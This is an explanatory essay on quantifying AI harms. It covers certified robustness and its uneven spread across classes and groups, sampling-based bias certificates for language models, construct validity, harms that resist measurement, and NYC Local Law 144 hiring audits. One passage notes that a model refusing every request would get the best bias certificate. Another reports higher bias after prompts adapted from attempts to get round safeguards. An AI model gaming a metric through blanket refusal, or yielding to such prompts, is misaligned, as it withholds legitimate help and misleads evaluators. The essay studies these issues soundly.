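The digit experiment does not carry over directly to photographs. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. In their photograph example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the image a distance of 19, more than six times the largest radius Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet in 2019. Small objects are a more realistic worry, since covering one up takes a much smaller change. A larger certified radius is therefore better only up to the point where the change starts to matter to people, and someone has to find that point for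 each task.

### Who gets the robustness

A single robustness figure can also hide differences between the kinds of thing a system recognises. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, measured certified accuracy separately for the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. With a standard smoothed classifier and $\sigma = 0.5$, they found:

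| Radius | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |

The earlier paper *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that smoothed classifiers had high certified error on cats and dogs and relatively low error on cars and ships.

Smoothing itself is partly responsible for the differences between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied it to networks trained without noisy images. As the noise rose to $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy fell to zero for more than three quarters of the classes. Cohen and colleagues avoid such a collapse by training on noisy images, but large differences between classes evidently remain.

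Jin and colleagues reduced the difference by adding a training penalty based on which classes the model confuses. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 14% to 20% for the worst class and fell from 41.4% to 41.2% overall. The worst-class improvement is modest and amounts to three more images, since they tested only 50 from each class. Still, nobody could have worked on the problem without calculating certified accuracy for each class.

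The same pattern raises a question of fairness when the groups are groups of people. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) define "robustness bias" as a difference between groups in how far their members lie from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. They illustrate it with a classifier that is right about everyone. Every fairness index based on its answers would therefore be perfect, but a small disturbance could flip the answer for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

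Nanda and colleagues then looked at real models, including several that estimate a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed and used only for illustration. In every model they trained on one of the face datasets, images of Black people tended to lie closer to the boundary, and images of Asian people further from it. For other groups the result varied between models, so an auditor would have to measure each model separately.

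These measurements are uncertain because nobody can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly in a large network. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, and smoothing gives a lower bound. Nanda and colleagues tested both methods on a simple model whose distances they could calculate exactly. For 125 of 151 groups, the estimates from attacks matched the exact calculation on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest. The estimates from smoothing matched for only 101, so an auditor who relied on smoothing alone would have got the direction wrong for about a third of the groups.

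Current benchmarks may still not measure whether robustness differs between groups. *FOCUS* compares accuracy between the sexes and between age groups, but calculates the robustness gap only once for each combination of model, dataset and task. An overall gap of 10 points could therefore consist of 2 points for men and 18 for women. The stated reason is that dividing the images again would leave very small groups, and the benchmark already accepts as few as five images in a quality category. With a larger collection of poor-quality images, existing methods could measure any harm that the overall gap hides.

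### Certifying language models by sampling

Smoothing is hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every answer and yields a guarantee only for the smoothed model. Exact methods require access to the model's internal workings and cannot handle models of this size. The paper also argues that checking a model for fairness on every possible prompt is futile, because some prompt will always produce a biased answer, so it proposes certifying how often bias occurs.

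*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a working method. The method starts with two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man's profession and about a woman's. It draws a random prefix from a stated distribution and adds it to the start of both prompts. An automatic detector then decides whether the difference between the model's two answers shows bias. After 50 random prefixes, a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts the count of unbiased results into upper and lower limits on the rate of unbiased answers, with 95% confidence.

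The formula is easy to follow when the detector finds no bias at all. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the highest rate it still allows is the one for which this chance is 2.5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the interval allows |
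|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |

A model that shows no bias in 50 trials could therefore still be biased in about one case in 14. If an employer used such a model for 10,000 applicants, up to 710 of them could be affected.

The certificate holds only for the distribution that the certifier stated, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave unbiased answers 92% to 100% of the time on average after random strings, but only 22% to 42% of the time after text adapted from prompts that people use to get round safeguards. Both certificates are correct, but neither would help a company that wants to summarise Spanish job applications, because neither distribution included such prompts.

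The rate also depends on the detector, which matched human judgement in 76% of cases in the test about professions. If a detector missed half of all biased answers and raised no false alarms, a certified limit of 7.1% would allow a true rate of up to about 14%. More trials would not correct this, because they only measure more precisely how often the detector raises an alarm. The method also counts a refusal to answer as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible certificate.

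A difference between two answers is also hard to interpret, because a language model may change its answer after any change of wording, even a harmless paraphrase. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore calls for a baseline in tests that swap one group for another. If changing "he" to "she" alters the answers no more often than a neutral rewording does, the cause may be instability rather than bias, though instability is also a defect.

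Recent work has made these certificates more explicit and extended them to other failures. In *Lumos* (2025), the certifier writes out the prompts, the test, the number of samples and the confidence level as a formal specification. Its examples use 1,000 samples for bias between groups and 200 for questions about precision medicine, both at 95% confidence. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm limits on the probability of an unacceptable answer to each prompt, and samples only the prompts. In a deliberately difficult privacy test with 300 prompts, it established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of the five models tested.

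Guarantees closer to the original idea, that a particular answer survives a disturbance, remain limited. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies disturbances that no attacker has chosen, and could certify unmodified models on some tasks, but only to a limited extent. Correcting the average shift that the disturbances cause in a model's outputs greatly improved the results on some tasks, but the guarantees are still conservative.

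### What a narrow guarantee is worth

None of these limits makes the certificates false, and in one respect they are better than most evidence about AI systems. A cleverer attack cannot overturn a proof that no change within a radius of 1.16 alters an answer. Certificates based on sampling have a similar advantage over fixed benchmarks. A benchmark result covers a list of prompts, which may have leaked into the model's training data, whereas a certificate covers every prompt in the distribution, including those nobody tried. A certificate can also be evidence against a vendor, who cannot dismiss the failures BEAVER found as a few unlucky examples, because its 42% is a lower limit.

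A certificate can cause harm when readers think it guarantees more than it does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper for certification researchers, that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may themselves create security risks. They also find that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. For example, a hospital that believes its scanner software is robust in general may stop checking blurred images by hand, which would leave it worse off than if it had no certificate.

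Vendors could prevent much of this by stating the scope of a result in a few lines. Instead of "certified unbiased", a vendor could write that an automatic detector found no bias in 50 trials with prompts from a published distribution, so the rate of detected bias is probably below 7.1%. It would add that the detector agrees with people about three times in four. This statement would be less effective as advertising, but an employer could compare the published prompts with its own and decide whether the result applies.

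## Which harms resist quantification, and why?

Many harms that certificates miss would show up under better tests, and an employer who can see which prompts a certifier used can ask for other prompts or a better detector. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) cites research on speech recognition systems with word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A vendor that published only the average error rate would hide this gap, though anyone with recordings from both groups could calculate it. The gap would then be an unmeasured harm, meaning one that existing methods could count but the chosen test did not.

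Some users of voice technology objected to having to adapt to it. One said, "I have to change how I speak and who I am". The error rate for this speaker might be close to zero because the speaker has already adapted to the machine. Researchers could count how many people adapt in this way, but the count would leave out why they mind. This harm resists quantification, which means that any number for it is disputed or leaves out what makes it a harm.

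One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person complaining would still have a complaint if the system got a perfect result on the best possible test. Equal error rates for natural speech would satisfy someone who objected to the errors. But a patient who wanted to know why a hospital refused her treatment would still have no explanation after an auditor proved that its refusals were equally accurate for every group.

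### Five types of harm

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system depicts social groups in ways that reinforce an unjust hierarchy | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
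| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups | A recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above other people's |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | A speech recogniser makes more errors with Black speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or someone's sense of self and control | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
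| Societal | Effects build up in institutions, culture or the environment | Automated accounts spread political disinformation |

Selection rates cover allocative harm, and error rates cover quality of service. Some harms in the other three types can also be measured. Societal harm includes the electricity used to train models, which can be metered. Interpersonal harm includes loss of dignity, but also physical injuries, which hospitals count. An assessor therefore has to examine each complaint, rather than rely on its type, to see whether a number could capture it, and if not, why not.

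Shelby and colleagues also warn that a list of harms can draw attention away from the harms it omits. Their own list is based on mainly Eurocentric scholarship and leaves out much of what community groups have reported.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as a person's social status or a teacher's effectiveness. They call such a thing a construct and infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this idea into research on algorithmic fairness and argued that many of the harms discussed in that field come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

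Validity differs from reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who received a score of 6 out of 100 from a statistical model one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. A reliable score can still be invalid. The health-care algorithm that used future costs as a proxy for illness could have given every patient the same score each time and still ranked Black patients too low. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of error, with random errors affecting reliability and systematic errors affecting validity.

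A measure's validity also depends on what it is used for. Standing height is a good guide to how high to build a kitchen counter for someone who stands to cook, but not for someone who uses a wheelchair.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to apply this to language models. Its example starts with a broad concept that people understand in many different ways, text that demeans social groups. The researchers narrow it to an explicit definition, which might cover three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Next they build the instrument by writing guidelines and training annotators to find the patterns. Finally they apply it to a sample of the model's outputs and add up the counts.

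Because no answer key exists for a concept like this, they suggest seven ways of looking for weaknesses:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list omits common slurs |
| Content | Does it cover what matters in the concept, and only that? | Disabled people object that the list omits calling them "inspirational" |
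| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | The annotators' counts resemble those of a trained classifier |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | The counts differ from scores for text that is merely hostile |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | High counts are more common when the prompt mentions one of the groups |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Outputs with high counts attract more complaints |
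| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A filter that uses the counts blocks advice to disabled people on writing about their own lives |

Someone who objects to the omission of "inspirational" is disputing the definition, so better software or more careful annotators would not answer the objection. Wallach and colleagues therefore want researchers to write the definition down separately, which would let disabled people argue about it without reading code. AI developers often skip this step, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets little attention in AI evaluation.

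### When people dispute the concept

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, lack an explicit definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers their developers relied on had to use their own. Some might count a statistically true generalisation about a group while others might not, so a model's score partly reflects which crowdworkers the developers hired.

Fairness is contested in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach think ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute over the risk tool COMPAS was about values, though it seemed to be about statistics, because equal error rates and equal predictive value reflect different ideas of how a fair system should treat people. More data could not have settled a disagreement about values. They add that some ideas of fairness do not fit any comparison of rates. They cite a philosopher's four accounts of equal opportunity and judge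 that such metrics could capture one or two at most.

Developers have nonetheless tried to measure representational harm, with partial success. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviews ten self-audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic published for earlier generations of their models, which together contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination. In one type, the model reads that Nancy and Donald stayed behind to talk to their teacher after a maths class, and must answer who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown", and a model that often picks Nancy is relying on a stereotype. Google also counted how often its PaLM 2 model used the wrong pronoun when it translated from 26 languages into English. These tests give clear results because their designers chose cases with a right answer.

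But 17 of the 23 evaluations assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke biased answers, or started from material such as hate speech. Ordinary users making everyday requests can also get biased results. Shieh and Monroe-White cite a study in which researchers had a model write résumés for people with different names. The model gave women less work experience than men and gave no one with a Black name an engineering job. These differences can be counted, so the self-audits could have measured this harm but did not.

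Other tests had weak construct validity. Several self-audits used automatic toxicity scores, which can be badly wrong. In one example, an automated system flagged as toxic a person's account of white men shouting a racial slur at a relative. Meta used a program that rates text as positive or negative, largely based on its words. Such a program would probably rate a text that calls disabled people "inspirational" as positive, because the word is positive.

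Better tests could fix some of this, but they will not produce a number that everyone accepts as the amount of stereotyping in a model. A developer can still list specific patterns and report how often they appear in a specified sample of outputs. People who reject the list can then propose additions, and someone can count again with those included.

### When small harms add up

Suppose five automated systems decide in turn who sees an advertisement for a training course, who gets an invitation, who passes a test, who receives a grant and who gets a place. At each stage, women get through at 95% of the men's rate. Each system has an impact ratio of 0.95 and easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is $0.95^5$, or 0.77, which fails.

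An auditor who followed applicants from start to finish could measure this harm, so it doesn't resist quantification. It goes unmeasured because each company holds only its own records and is responsible only for its own system. A similar problem arises when many employers use the same screening tool and it rejects the same applicant everywhere.

Harm can also build up across a single system's outputs. Shieh and Monroe-White quote a story that a model wrote when a user asked for one about a star student who mentors a struggling student. The model made John the star and had him help Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico. One such story does little damage, since real classrooms contain such pairs. A researcher could collect a thousand stories and count how often the struggling student has a foreign name. The effect on children who read such stories for years is much harder to establish,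 because the researcher would need comparable children who had not read them.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, describe a far graver case, in which Facebook had the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar in 2018. Critics accused the platform of playing a "key role" in a conflict that had driven 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessment listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, including the risk that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis.

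A figure for the refugees existed, so lack of data cannot explain the omission. But nobody could calculate how many of them would have stayed at home if Facebook had never operated in Myanmar. Metcalf and colleagues point out that measuring an effect often means comparing the world with an imagined one, which is partly a thought experiment. Any estimate of Facebook's share of the displacement would therefore be open to dispute. This uncertainty is a good reason to leave out a precise share, but it does not justify leaving out what happened to the refugees.

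### From harms to impacts

Metcalf and colleagues use the Myanmar case to distinguish harms from impacts. A harm is what someone suffers, and an impact is a measurable stand-in for it that an organisation can report and answer for. Before a company builds a factory, for example, an environmental assessment may estimate how much pollution will enter a river, but it does not measure the illnesses that follow or the loss to people who used to swim there.

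A stand-in measure can work well if experts establish how it relates to the harm. Chemists can trace a toxin through groundwater, doctors can study its effects on the body, and psychologists can test how exposed children learn. But a stand-in can also give false comfort, as when regulators permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later found to impair children's thinking and behaviour.

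An algorithm can have the same problem. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff did not investigate, and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care if staff did. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who objected that neither event is abuse. Both partly reflect how neighbours and officials behave. If officials are quicker to remove children from poor families, greater accuracy will only make the tool better at predicting those removals.

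More careful assessment cannot fully solve this. To check whether an assessment covers the right harms, an assessor needs a list of the harms people might suffer, and such a list usually comes from an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when developers, regulators, researchers and the people affected agree, in front of a body with the power to demand changes, that the list is good enough. Whether the list counts as complete therefore depends on their agreement, which a later complaint can reopen.

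### Putting different things on one scale

Once harms have become impacts, an organisation can add them up and trade them off. Sociologists call this commensuration, which means comparing different things by a common metric. It is often useful, as when a hospital compares treatments by the years of life they save. But it implies that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. In the Fairness Score of 2022, a good result for sex could offset a bad one for race, even though a person who suffers racial discrimination gains nothing from the good result for sex.

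Espeland, in *Legally Mediated Identity*, studied people who refused such a comparison. A proposed dam in Arizona threatened to displace Yavapai residents of the Fort McDowell Reservation from their ancestral land. The Bureau of Reclamation adopted a formal framework for rational decisions to prepare the environmental impact statement that US law required. The residents said that their land was not for sale, and some officials took this as bargaining for a higher price. A higher valuation would have repeated the mistake, because the residents denied that the land could be priced at all.

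Trainor's *Realms of Value* explains that economic valuation clashes with moral and cultural values because it measures what people would pay and treats goods as replaceable, while people often express those values as obligations or as part of who they are. Trainor also distinguishes incommensurable things from incomparable ones. Someone can have good reasons to keep a family home rather than take a better-paid job elsewhere, without having a unit that measures both. So people can still make decisions about a harm without putting it on a common scale.

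### No reasons and no one to ask

Some complaints concern how an organisation treats people, regardless of what it decides. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman who kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and complained that "there's no way to tell your app" to stop. A measure of the advertisements' relevance would record a few errors, but not that she could not correct them, which was part of what hurt her.

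Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 10,000 cases and gets 99.9% of them right, without giving reasons or allowing appeals. It makes ten mistakes. A more accurate system might decide every case correctly, but all 10,000 people would still lack an explanation.

Jacobs and Wallach report that many American school districts used statistical scores to decide whether to keep teachers, often giving teachers no way to contest the result. One fifth-grade teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

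An auditor can count some aspects of procedure, such as how long appeals take or how often they succeed, but these figures are hard to interpret on their own. If only 1% of people appeal, the decisions may be good, or people may have learned that appealing is pointless. An auditor can also check a procedure without scoring it. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) propose that audits verify whether people can get the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible human and receive a timely remedy. An auditor could test this by filing an appeal and seeing who answers.

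### When the task itself is the problem

Greater accuracy can make a harm worse. Shelby and colleagues mention a father who learned from a shop's marketing that his daughter was pregnant. The shop's prediction was correct, and a less accurate system would have let her tell him herself.

A developer of software that guesses people's gender from their faces could make the error rates equal for men and women, but software with only those two categories has no right answer for a non-binary person. Adding a third category would help with that, but it would not help someone who does not want a machine to guess their gender at all, because even a correct guess takes away their choice about whether to reveal it.

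Ragnedda and Ruiu apply this point to public policy. They argue that a statistically balanced system can still support a punitive welfare policy, or surveillance that nobody should have automated. In Amsterdam, representatives of welfare recipients opposed a fraud-prediction model that the city was trying to make fair. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors record who chose a system's objective, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without the system.

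Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors should not decide welfare policy. They say that auditors should only make the choice visible so that legislators, courts and the people affected can challenge it.

### Surveys, ratings and damages

Subjectivity and disagreement do not prevent people from putting a number on a harm. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, people report in surveys whether staff were respectful, and courts award money for distress. Wallach and colleagues note that social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years.

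Survey numbers can capture a lot about a harm such as disrespect. Suppose a benefits office replaces its staff with a chatbot, and the share of 1,000 clients who say the office treats them with respect falls from 80% to 60%. The survey shows that the problem is common and has grown. With a few more questions, it could show which clients feel it most. A manager would also find 200 more dissatisfied clients much harder to ignore than one angry letter.

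However, the survey measures how people feel, and people can suffer an indignity without feeling it. If the chatbot secretly labels a client a likely fraudster, that client may still report excellent treatment. The percentage also doesn't show what the office did to each person, so managers would need interviews or written complaints to know what to change. Reporting only an average rating can also hide the humiliation of a few clients among many who were mildly satisfied.

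Damages work differently. A court first decides the defendant wronged the claimant, usually gives reasons, and then sets a sum. The sum shows roughly how serious the court considers the wrong compared with others, and gives the claimant something of use. It does not mean the defendant could have bought permission in advance. If a company budgeted the same sum as the expected cost of humiliating a customer, it would be treating the award as a price, much as the officials in Arizona did with the Yavapai land.

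A lack of damages is also poor evidence that nobody suffered harm. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) observe that courts find algorithmic harms "non-cognizable", meaning not the kind of injury a court can consider. They suggest a system of impact assessments could give the public procedural rights, including the right to see and contest a company's documents.

Some philosophers make the bolder claim that measuring certain goods changes them. Justice Everywhere's *Can Grading Love & Care be an Injustice?* considers someone with a legitimate claim to love and care who receives only acts that efficiently improve wellbeing. The post concedes that it is hard to say exactly what the person has lost. The bolder claim seems too strong for measurement in general, since surveying a nurse's patients doesn't make her less kind. It is more plausible when a care home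 chooses every act for its effect on a score.

The thought experiment about a perfect result separates two kinds of harm. Stereotypes in stories and résumés, disadvantages that build up over several decisions, and feelings of distress are hard to measure, but better definitions, larger samples and shared records would help. A score misdescribes the harm when someone receives no reasons, has no one to appeal to, or objects to the classification itself. Each of these people has a claim that good results for others cannot offset. Counting them is still worthwhile. A report that a benefits office gave no reasons to 10,000 people describes the problem correctly, whereas a dignity score of 0.92 would suggest that the office had met most of its obligations.

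## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, it has required some employers to measure unequal selection rates, which are among the easiest harms to count. Employers must also publish the results, so outsiders can check how companies and auditors use a fairness metric in practice.

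### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains the law and the city's 2023 rules for applying it. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

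The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, but only if the employer relies heavily on that output. Under the rules, this means the output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written test 30% needs an audit. If it gave the score and the interview 50% each, it wouldn't need one, even though the score would have more weight than before.

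For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. They also note that the law excludes tools whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person chose them in order to discriminate.

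For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Reporting the combinations is a strength because it would expose a tool that selects only Black men and white women, like the one in the earlier example.

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead reports the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

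Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The ratio of these rates is 0.33, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

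The required categories leave out age, disability and religion, so a tool could reject every applicant over 60 and still have perfect ratios throughout its audit. The rules are also vague about what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an audit might cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or some part of it.

### Pooled data, test data and small groups

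Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. They may pool records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, so an employer could supply 1% of the records, barely affect the resulting ratios, and still publish them as evidence about its own hiring.

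If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data from another source. The summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained or generated the data.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's examples, which covers about 2,600 applicants, only one of the 23 impact ratios is below 0.8. That ratio, 0.789, is for the 17 Native American women, so the auditor could omit it. The exemption makes some sense, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the missing ratio. But the same groups are likely to fall below 2% in audit after audit, and nobody is required to combine the audits to get a larger sample.

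### Looking for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

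The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices about automated tools from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a public report might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might think its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have decided to keep its audit private. Some employers may have sent notices by post or email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Others may have posted the documents where the students failed to find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

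The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Hiring software may be that even-handed, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before their study began, removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the employer did not respond to their inquiry.

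### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

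In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The 53% is easier to reconcile with the earlier figure of nine in 386 than it seems, because that figure counts individual ratios. A full set of tables in the city's format has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one low ratio. So a single low ratio in an audit is weak evidence of discrimination, particularly if the group is small.

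Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. In some cases, auditors made the test data by assigning applicants scores from a random-number function. Random scores for two large groups will give a ratio close to 1 whatever the tool does, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

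The main difficulty with historical data was working out whose hiring the figures described. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling data may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue could easily assume the figures described JetBlue's own hiring.

Many reports also lacked basic information. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the type of job. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers might have stopped using their tools, skipped the annual audit, or posted the new one somewhere else.

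Some vendors and auditors presented the results as proof that the tools were unbiased. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor chose the standards itself. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

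### When race or sex is unknown

Applicants often don't state their race or sex. The rules require auditors to leave these people out of the calculations and report how many there were. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has $a_{app}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{sel}$, and another $x$ applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all $x$ belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes, depending on whether the tool rejected all of them or selected all of them:

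$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \le SR_a \le \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Dividing each extreme by the selection rate of the most-selected group, which the method holds fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's example can illustrate this. It covers about 2,600 applicants and mentions another 250 whose sex or race is unknown. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. If the 250 unknown people were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 of 640, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

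The 250 people whose group is unknown are very unlikely to all belong to the same one. A milder assumption is that they have the same mix of groups as everyone else, which would make about 38 of them Black. The table applies both assumptions to three groups, treating the sex and race of all 250 people as unknown.

| Group | Published ratio | Range if all 250 belong to the group | Range if the 250 resemble the known applicants |
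|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The missing data can hardly change the conclusion about women, but the ratio for Black applicants could be below 0.8 even under the milder assumption. For the 41 Native American applicants, almost any result is possible under the extreme assumption.

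Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people had unknown demographics. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, and under the milder one, 28% could be. Both percentages assume the worst outcome for each group, so neither is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8. But they show that many of the reported ratios of at least 0.8 depend on the outcomes of people the auditor left out.

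Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by using the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown. They should already have the records to calculate it, because the tool selected or rejected these applicants too. If it selected 120 of the 250, for example, the ratio for Black applicants would be between 0.63 and 1.10, however many of the 250 were Black. The law does not require auditors to report this selection rate, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do.

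### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

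The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was even told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out Local Law 144 audits.)

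The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Nobody has proved these violations, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

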